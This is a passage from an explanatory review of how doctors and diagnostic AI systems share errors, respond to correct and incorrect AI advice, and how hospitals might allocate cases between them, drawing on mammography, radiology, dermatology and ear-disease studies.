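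Doctors and AI systems can all get the hardest cases wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested a commercial system called Doctorina and four other AI systems on 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, all five systems put a wrong diagnosis first. Every physician who responded also did so in seven of those eight.

In mammography, the errors of radiologists and AI also partly overlap. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The better model detected 90% of the cancers that the radiologists had found and 83% of those they had missed, so it was more likely to miss a cancer that they had also missed.

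In ordinary screening, nobody can count the cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed until they are found later. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how German researchers used an AI alongside two radiologists to screen 15,356 women. Both the AI and the radiologists flagged 92 of the cancers, only the radiologists flagged 13, and only the AI flagged 10. If the AI's errors were independent of the radiologists', these counts would imply that they missed only one or two cancers together.

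That is probably far too few. Germany's screening programme detected about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016. At that rate, radiologists who found 105 cancers would have missed about 45, and the AI's 10 extra detections would leave about 35 missed by both. Some of those may not have been visible yet, but the gap is large enough to make it dangerous to assume that the radiologists' and AI's errors are independent.

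The AI found 10 extra cancers but also raised 139 extra false alarms, or about 14 for each extra cancer. The nine invasive cancers among the 10 were all of a relatively low-risk type, while the 13 cancers the AI missed included four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. A hospital that gave every missed cancer the same cost would therefore overvalue what the AI added. AI and human readers may also miss tumours of different sizes. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed.

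### An audit before the hospital adopts an AI

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital count shared errors on its own cases before using a language model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan before seeing the AI's. The hospital would run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both against a standard chosen in advance, and sort the cases by whether the clinician, the AI, both or neither was right. It would then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because separate judgements show only which errors the AI could correct.

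In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases by Amoei and colleagues, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the AI in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The audit's 1.5% is 2.1 times as high. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if this ratio exceeds a threshold such as 1.2, so this model would fail.

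Even a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would rarely pass an audit of this size. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of shared-error rates reasonably compatible with the data, lies below the limit of 0.86%. With 1,000 cases, that allows at most two shared errors, but a model and clinicians with independent errors would share seven on average, so the model would pass only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, the limit allows about 145 shared errors and they would average 142, so the model would pass 60% of the time. A 90% chance of passing would take about 40,000 cases, each with a reliable final diagnosis. Few hospitals could manage that even once for one product, and Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit after every major update.

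A limit on overlap is also a poor guide to whether the AI is worth having. In the hypothetical audit, the AI is right in 80 cases that the clinician gets wrong, and a limit on overlap ignores them. In the running example, the doctor and the AI share more than three times as many misses as they would if their errors were independent, yet letting either raise the alarm still costs less than using the doctor or the AI alone.

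The limit also treats a shared miss and a shared false alarm alike, though one costs ten times as much as the other. Amoei and colleagues partly address this by asking for a stricter limit on errors that cause serious harm. It would be better to count missed cases and false alarms in separate tables and compare the total costs. A high overlap would still be a sign that the hospital shouldn't estimate shared errors by multiplying the two error rates.

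The audit is only a proposal so far. Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-cell count that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

### When the doctor sees the AI's judgement

Separate judgements show how many errors doctor and AI could correct for each other, but the number they actually correct depends on what happens when they disagree. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), either an AI or a radiologist marked suspicious areas on mammograms. A second radiologist then saw the marks and made the final decision. The first readers missed cancer in 52 of the 1,760 readings. The second readers caught 20 of these and missed the other 32, but they also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI.

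The second readers therefore missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, but only 4% of those the first reader had marked. Some cancers are harder to detect, which would produce some of this gap even if the two readers worked separately. But the gap is much wider than the one Jiang and colleagues found, so seeing the first reader's marks probably contributed.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for how accurate a person will be after seeing advice. Let *d* be the doctor's accuracy on her own and *a* the AI's. When they disagree, she follows correct advice with probability *r* and wrong advice with probability *w*. Then

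accuracy with advice = *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *d*) × *a* × *r*

The three terms are the cases where both were right from the start, those where the doctor was right and kept her answer, and those where she was wrong and accepted the correction. The formula assumes independent errors, and that she never changes an answer the AI agrees with. The four-cell count makes the independence assumption unnecessary:

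errors with advice = both wrong + only doctor wrong × (1 − *r*) + only AI wrong × *w*

Even a doctor who always followed correct advice and never followed wrong advice would still make the shared errors. In the running example, these cost 39 units if errors are independent and 150 if they overlap. Reducing that cost requires new information, such as another test.

When people in Berger and colleagues' data disagreed with the AI, they followed its advice 34% of the time on average if it was correct and 20% if it was wrong. If the doctor did the same, advice would lower her error cost from 290 units to 245 with independent errors and 260 with overlapping ones. Both are higher than the AI's 240, so on errors alone the hospital would do better to let the AI decide. These calculations assume that the AI judges without seeing the doctor's opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and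 harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that seeing it can steer a language model toward harmful recommendations as well as accurate ones.

The value of advice can also depend on how many patients are ill. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half showing cancer, in pairs with and without AI support. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. False alarms fell from 124 to 53. At 10 units per missed cancer and 1 per false alarm, the AI made the result 159 units worse. With the same error rates at 10% prevalence, it would save about 108 units per 1,000 patients, because there are many more healthy people to spare from false alarms. The actual result could differ, since radiologists may read differently when they expect fewer cancers.

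### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues compare advice with a method in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements, trying every possible pair of people on each case. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy. The others included deepfake videos and hotel reviews.

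The tiebreaker method was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, or 4.45 points when pooled. It detected more of what people were looking for in every dataset, but reduced false alarms in only half of them. People who were least accurate on their own gained the most, 8 points compared with 1.9 for the most accurate.

The difference comes from how disagreements are resolved. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted correct advice. Tiebreakers did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. They rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. Using a tiebreaker still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

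The average rates imply that the tiebreaker method would be right in about 77% of cases, roughly the same as the AI alone, and people with advice in about 74%. Complementarity, where person and AI together do better than either alone, is harder to achieve. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, shows mathematically that the method is most likely to achieve this when people and AI are about equally accurate and their decisions are not too closely correlated.

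The table applies the average rates for advice and tiebreaking to the running example. The comparison is rough because many of the judgements came from non-medical tasks.

| Arrangement | Cost, independent errors | Cost, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 290 | 290 |
| AI alone | 240 | 240 |
| Both must raise the alarm | 329 | 300 |
| Doctor decides after seeing advice | 245 | 260 |
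| Second doctor settles disagreements | 218 | 238 |
| Either can raise the alarm | 201 | 230 |

A second doctor would have to read 191 cases if errors are independent and 95 if they overlap. Compared with advice, this saves about 0.14 units per extra reading with independent errors and 0.23 with overlapping ones, so a second reading is worthwhile only if her time for it costs less than that. If she were as accurate on disputed cases as the first doctor is on all patients, the costs would fall to 113 and 188 units, respectively. But disputed cases are usually harder, so a hospital has good reason to give them to its most experienced doctors, as Berger and colleagues suggest.

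Nobody in these datasets was acting as a tiebreaker when they answered. The simulation therefore can't show whether a doctor who knows that a case has already caused a disagreement would look more carefully or just be quicker to raise an alarm.

### Trusting an alarm too much

Advice can make a doctor's decisions worse even when it contains useful information. Suppose an AI has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, but a doctor trusts it as if both were 90%. On her own, she puts one patient's chance of disease at 3%. The AI flags him, which should raise her estimate to about 7%, still below the treatment threshold of 9%. She raises it to 22% and treats him. She puts another patient's chance at 30%, and the AI clears him. Her estimate should fall to about 16%, but she lowers it to 5% and sends him home. Without the AI, she would have made the better choice for both patients.

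Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, analyse this problem for any alarm that is either on or off. They measure the ability to tell danger from safety by a number called *d′*, which is 0 for pure guessing and about 2.6 for reader B. For a person with ability *d′*<sub>H</sub> and an alarm with ability *d′*<sub>A</sub>, the best they can achieve together is approximately

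*d′* = √(*d′*<sub>H</sub>² + *d′*<sub>A</sub>² − 0.3 × *d′*<sub>H</sub> × *d′*<sub>A</sub>)

Combining a person with an alarm brings the largest gain when the two are similarly good. If both have a *d′* of 1, the best combination reaches about 1.3. If the person's *d′* stays at 1, an alarm with a *d′* of 0.5 raises performance only to about 1.08, and adding the person to an alarm with a *d′* of 2 raises it only to about 2.06.

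To reach this maximum, the person has to give the alarm the right weight. She should accept weaker evidence of danger when it sounds and demand stronger evidence when it is silent, by an amount that depends on the alarm's accuracy. If she adjusts too much, her performance moves towards that of the alarm alone, so a weak alarm can make her perform worse than she would without it. Ignoring a weak alarm barely reduces her performance, but ignoring a strong one can make the combination worse than the alarm alone.

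In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give useless alarms too much weight and good ones too little. The formula also assumes that the person and the alarm have independent information, which they often don't, so the achievable gains are probably smaller than it implies.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor can also give an AI's advice too much weight when it repeats evidence she has already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises a patient's chance of disease to 6.5%. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw, the chance stays at 6.5%.

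Amin and colleagues model a doctor who knows how accurate the AI is but treats all its information as new. They define overlap as the share of the AI's information that she already has. If less than half overlaps, the AI always improves her estimates, even though she counts some evidence twice. If more than half overlaps, the AI improves her estimates only if it is accurate enough, and a weak AI makes them worse. At very high overlap, the doctor using the AI never does better than the more accurate of the two would alone.

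In one of their examples, two-thirds of the AI's information overlaps with the doctor's. Combining the two is best only if the AI's information is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as hers, where precision measures how closely information tracks the truth. Below that range the doctor should work alone, and above it the AI should. An AI half as precise as the doctor raises her average squared error by about 1%, while one as precise as she is lowers it by about 4%. Both effects are small. Squared error also treats overestimating and underestimating a risk as equally bad, even though a missed case and a false alarm do different amounts of harm.

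In the model, the AI alone eventually does best as it improves, but only because the doctor never learns to allow for the overlap. If she did, AI information could never make her decisions worse on average. Better training could help, as could an interface that separates new evidence from what she already knows. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss. Berger and colleagues' data suggest the opposite problem in many tasks, since people rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. Persuading such people to trust the AI more could help where it provides new information, but would make double-counting worse where it doesn't.

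## How clinicians respond to correct and incorrect AI advice

In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with the AI accepted on average 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice, but many of those judgements were not medical. Among clinicians, both rates vary widely between experiments, partly because the experiments' designs differ so much.

### How the experiments work

Researchers collect cases with an established diagnosis, ask clinicians to judge them with AI advice, and compare the results with a baseline. The baseline can be the same clinicians working without AI, often months apart so that they forget the cases, or a second group assigned at random. Some experiments use a real AI and whatever mistakes it makes, while others use made-up advice with errors inserted in chosen cases.

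An experiment with only correct advice can't distinguish good judgement from blind copying. A doctor who accepted every suggestion would score 100%.

Planting many errors in an experiment can also make scepticism look helpful when it could do harm in a clinic. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases each, with wrong advice in 11. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, so they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% for someone who accepted everything. If they behaved the same way with an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, they would be right 82% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who accepted everything. With these acceptance rates, accepting everything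 does better whenever the AI's error rate is below about 25%.

More generally, if correct advice raises accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *l*, the advice improves accuracy overall as long as the AI's error rate is below

*g* / (*g* + *l*)

In the radiography experiment from the first section, *g* was 13.4 and *l* was 4.8, so even an AI that was wrong 70% of the time would have raised accuracy slightly. Calculating the break-even error rate requires measuring the gain from correct advice as well as the damage from wrong advice.

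Planted errors also tend to fall on different cases from real ones. A real AI often fails on cases that are hard for people too, where the doctor may have been wrong even without the bad advice. A researcher can plant an error in a case that almost every doctor gets right, which overstates the harm from wrong advice. On the other hand, a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who meets an error every few minutes, so a study could also understate the harm. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

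### The damage from wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from mammography. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

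| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, correct suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As Sánchez points out, real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The 12 wrong suggestions lowered the least experienced group's average accuracy by 18 percentage points. If one suggestion in 20 were wrong and the radiologists were just as easily misled, the loss would be 3 points. A wrong rating also does not always result in a wrong decision, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same follow-up.

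An AI's failure to mark a cancer can also mislead clinicians. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without AI, which makes the fall easier to interpret than the one in Dratsch's study. Missed cancers are also the more expensive kind of error. At the running example's prices, 32 more of them per 100 unmarked cancers would cost 320 units.

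Training in AI doesn't seem to make physicians immune to its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the suggestions unchanged, while the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

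Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on a scale that covered their diagnoses, the evidence they cited and the next steps they proposed. Those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the advice did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in each altered case was about 28 points. An AI that made such errors in one case in 20 would then lower the average score by only 1.4 points. Every physician had access to AI and had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, or whether the course helped.

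Doctors may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 emergency and internal medicine physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each received accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI. Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38 points more often. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy, though radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

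Gaube and colleagues also classed physicians as "susceptible" if they got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, and "critical" if they got both right. Among radiologists, 28% fell into each group. Chance would produce similar figures. Radiologists were wrong in about half of these cases, so if all of them were equally easy to mislead, about 25% would be wrong both times and 25% right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were susceptible and 17% were critical, which is also close to the 39% and 14% expected by chance. These results are therefore weak evidence that there are two types of doctor, and two cases per person are too few to identify doctors who need extra supervision.

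Clinicians have also followed wrong automated advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research on ECG machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the machine's diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners, which exposed patients to harm.

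### When outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting a bad AI once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since both groups responded identically to the drug. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

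| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
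| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the label led a typical physician to withhold the drug from about ten more "less sensitive" patients than other patients, out of 30 in each group. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five fewer patients recovered.

In the first experiment, physicians saw little evidence of how "highly sensitive" patients fared without the drug, because they treated nearly all of them and left only about three untreated on average. They had more evidence in the second experiment, where about 25 of the 60 patients went untreated and most of those recovered, but they still rated the drug as moderately effective. They may have made this mistake partly because they misunderstood the question. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients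 who recovered, so many physicians may have reported that figure instead of the difference the drug made. But that wouldn't explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for the "less sensitive" patients, who recovered just as often.

Physicians' stated views of the AI's reliability did not predict whether they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label at first was reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody told them the AI was untested. In practice, doctors would have a medical history to check the label against. They would also see fewer similar patients, wait longer for results and often never hear how a patient did, so they could find it harder than the volunteers did to learn from outcomes.

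### Clinicians who hold their ground

Other research found physicians much harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its answers in fluent prose. For laypeople, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians stayed about as accurate even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

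Even for the laypeople, an AI with explanations would improve overall accuracy if it was wrong less than about 38% of the time. But a fluent, incorrect explanation could still persuade someone to ignore a melanoma, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that harm.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, which also suggests that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's text. The trial compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored good advice, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

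Automation neglect, which means ignoring good advice, may do as much harm as automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test why they gained so little.

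*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. The problem may be more common than this suggests, because a study can detect it only if the AI makes mistakes during the study. The review also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and others lost trust sharply after seeing an AI fail, even when it was performing as well as expected.

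### Whether explanations help

In principle, an explanation lets a doctor check the AI's reasoning and reject bad advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

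| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

GPT-4's accuracy on the list counts only its first choice. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over no AI.

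Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's errors. The last column offers little support for this, since radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and only 13 when it made a list. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists were 94% accurate with the reasoning and 96% with the list. However, radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a different analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

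Doctors often followed wrong advice from the list, but this finding rests on only seven cases. Some of the wrong answers may also have been close to correct. In one case, the patient had an eye melanoma that had spread, and the list began with "metastatic carcinoma", which a radiologist could easily have written without help. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes doctors feel they have considered everything. This is plausible, but their study did not test it.

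In the nursing experiment described in the first section, explanations barely mattered. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the 462 participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results under one of four conditions: no AI, a predicted chance of an emergency, highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition, or both prediction and highlights. They then rated their concern from 0 to 10. The prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed the highlights even when the highlighted data didn't support it.

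The most misleading predictions cut performance by up to 120%. If performance means how much more concern participants showed for emergencies than for stable patients, a fall of more than 100% means they worried more about the stable ones. For example, if the unaided gap were 4 points, a 60% improvement would widen it to 6.4, while a 120% fall would turn it into −0.8. With so few licensed nurses and only ten cases, the exact figures may not apply to experienced staff. But its large sample and comparison with unaided work make the study one of the stronger demonstrations that a prominent prediction can override evidence on the same screen.

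The wider literature is just as divided. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice.

### Counting corrected and spoiled diagnoses together

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) counted both the errors that doctors corrected with AI advice and the correct diagnoses they changed to incorrect ones. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors in South Korea judged 100 images of eardrums, first alone and then three months later with an AI that was 95% accurate. For each image, they chose one of two diseases or neither.

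| Doctors | Assessments | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Errors corrected | Correct diagnoses spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 300 | 78.7% | 89.7% | 48 | 15 |
| Senior residents | 500 | 65.0% | 93.8% | 155 | 11 |
| Junior residents | 500 | 54.4% | 86.6% | 181 | 20 |
| All | 1,300 | 64.1% | 90.1% | 384 | 46 |

Even the figure of 46 overstates the harm from bad advice, because the AI had disagreed with the doctor's correct diagnosis in only 13 of those cases. In the other 33, the doctor first gave the same correct answer as the AI and then changed it. Yi and colleagues attribute those changes to ordinary inconsistency between two readings.

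The published counts allow an estimate of how the doctors responded when the AI disagreed with them. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer about 85% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they ended up with a wrong answer about 30% of the time. They were therefore much more willing to accept corrections, and somewhat more easily misled, than the people in Berger and colleagues' data.

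The value of this depends on whether the errors were missed cases or false alarms. The next table treats every error as one or the other and shows the net saving in units, where a false alarm counts as 1 unit. The second column assumes that half of the errors the AI corrected, and half of those it caused, were missed cases. The other two assume the worst case for the AI, in which every error it corrected was a false alarm and every error it caused was a missed case.

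| Cost of a missed case | Equal mix, 46 spoiled | Worst case, 46 spoiled | Worst case, 13 spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | 338 | 371 |
| 2 | 507 | 292 | 358 |
| 5 | 1,014 | 154 | 319 |
| 10 | 1,859 | −76 | 254 |
| 20 | 3,549 | −536 | 124 |

If all 46 are counted against the AI, the worst case becomes a net loss once a missed case is more than 8.3 times as bad as a false alarm. On these figures the advice was still clearly worth having, because the worst case is unlikely. Most of the errors that remained with AI support were false alarms, and the AI prevented many missed cases, raising junior residents' sensitivity from 67% to 87%.

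The size of the benefit is less certain. The doctors spent a median of three seconds on each image, so haste may partly explain their low accuracy without AI. They always worked with the AI second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or memory. The researchers also left out images on which two experts disagreed, which probably made the task easier for the AI. They left out images of completely normal ears too, and false alarms would matter more in a clinic where most ears are normal.

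The table shows how much the two response rates matter for the doctor and AI from the previous section, whose errors cost 290 and 240 units respectively when each works alone.

| Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Cost, independent errors | Cost, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 20% | 245 | 260 |
| 85% | 30% | 137 | 198 |
| 85% | 70% | 217 | 234 |

A doctor who responded like those in the ear study would do better than the AI alone, even if the doctor's errors overlapped with the AI's. A doctor who accepted 85% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice would do better than one who was cautious about both, provided the AI was at least roughly as good as the doctors. Experiments that measure only automation bias would rank the cautious doctor higher. With a much weaker AI, the cautious doctor would in fact do better.

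Even when pooled, the available trials don't show how much clinicians gain from AI in general. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Ten qualified, but only two could be combined to estimate accuracy. Those two suggest that clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost useless. Two studies that used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment showed a statistically significant gain of 4.9 points, but Wang and colleagues calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The models saved no time overall, and between 26% and 36% of the documentation they helped to write contained factual errors.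 A pooled average also mixes cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so a better estimate would still not show how clinicians respond to each.

### Why the results conflict

The AI's error rate explains much of the difference between the headline results. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases and found a large loss compared with error-free advice. Yi and colleagues used an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases and found a large gain compared with no advice. Both results could hold for the same doctors. The error rate can't explain why some doctors are much more likely than others to follow the same wrong advice.

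Expertise explains some of that. Inexperienced radiologists followed Dratsch's false ratings more than experienced ones did, and medical students deferred more than practising physicians in the Columbia experiment. But less experienced clinicians also make more errors that the AI can correct. In the ear study, junior residents who rejected the AI's advice diagnosed correctly only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for professors. Teaching juniors to be more sceptical of that AI would probably have made them less accurate, unless they also learned to recognise its mistakes.

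The task may affect how doctors respond to AI advice by determining how easily they can check it. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but that checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This fits the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, where physicians could check the labels only against outcomes. It fits mammography less well, because Dratsch's radiologists could see the whole image and still followed the wrong ratings. If the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, the doctor has no spot to check.

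How AI advice is presented also affects how clinicians respond, as the red bar in the nursing experiment shows. There is less reason to think that explanations protect doctors in general. They may help people who know enough to find a flaw and mislead people who don't, which would reconcile the Columbia results for physicians and laypeople.

None of this explains why very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings to more than half of the mammograms with false suggestions, while primary care physicians, who are not skin specialists, resisted wrong advice about skin disease. The ten correct suggestions that the radiologists saw first may have made them less cautious, or assigning a BI-RADS category may leave more room for doubt than naming a skin disease. Testing these explanations would require giving the same doctors both tasks, with the same rate of AI errors in each.

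It is also unclear which individuals are most likely to follow wrong advice. The review of factors in AI-assisted decisions found that clinicians who trust AI more also consistently accept more of its recommendations. But in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this particular AI was predicted what they did. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would follow inaccurate advice. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Asking clinicians how much they trust an AI is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they do when it is wrong.

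## Choosing which cases go to the AI, the doctor or both

Some doctors use AI advice well and others don't. Instead of giving every case to a doctor with AI advice, a hospital can let the AI decide some cases alone and give others to a doctor who never sees the AI's opinion. One reason to consider this is that, in the experiments reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

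### The allocation rule

For each case, the hospital should choose the arrangement with the lowest sum of expected error cost and human time. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, write this sum as

*m* × *V* + *C*

where *V* is the expected error cost of a case measured in missed cases, *m* is the price of one missed case in dollars, and *C* is the cost of the doctor's time. They count running the AI on one more case as free.

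Measuring *V* requires converting false alarms into missed cases. At the running example's prices, ten false alarms equal one missed case. Suppose that in a group of 100 similar cases, the AI alone would miss 3 ill patients and raise 10 false alarms, which equals 4 missed cases. A doctor would miss 1 and also raise 10 false alarms, which equals 2. She therefore avoids the equivalent of 2 missed cases, or 0.02 per case. If her time costs $10 per case, the hospital pays $1,000 for the group, so using her is worthwhile when a missed case costs more than $500.

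If the AI gives an accurate probability of disease, the rule is the testing range again, with the doctor in place of the test. The table gives the range for the doctor who misses 20 of 100 ill patients and raises false alarms about 10% of healthy ones, assuming she is equally accurate whatever probability the AI gives. The AI alone clears patients below this range and recommends treatment for those above it.

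| Price of a missed case | Her $10 in units | AI's probabilities at which she should decide |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 0.67 | None |
| $200 | 0.5 | 7.4% to 14% |
| $1,000 | 0.1 | 2.5% to 28% |
| $20,000 | 0.005 | 1.3% to 31% |

Even if the doctor's time were free, the range would only run from 1.2% to 31%. Among patients with a lower chance of disease, her false alarms would outweigh the missed cases she prevented. The ranges are probably too wide, because patients who are hard for the AI to diagnose are often hard for doctors too.

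### An experiment with 227 radiologists

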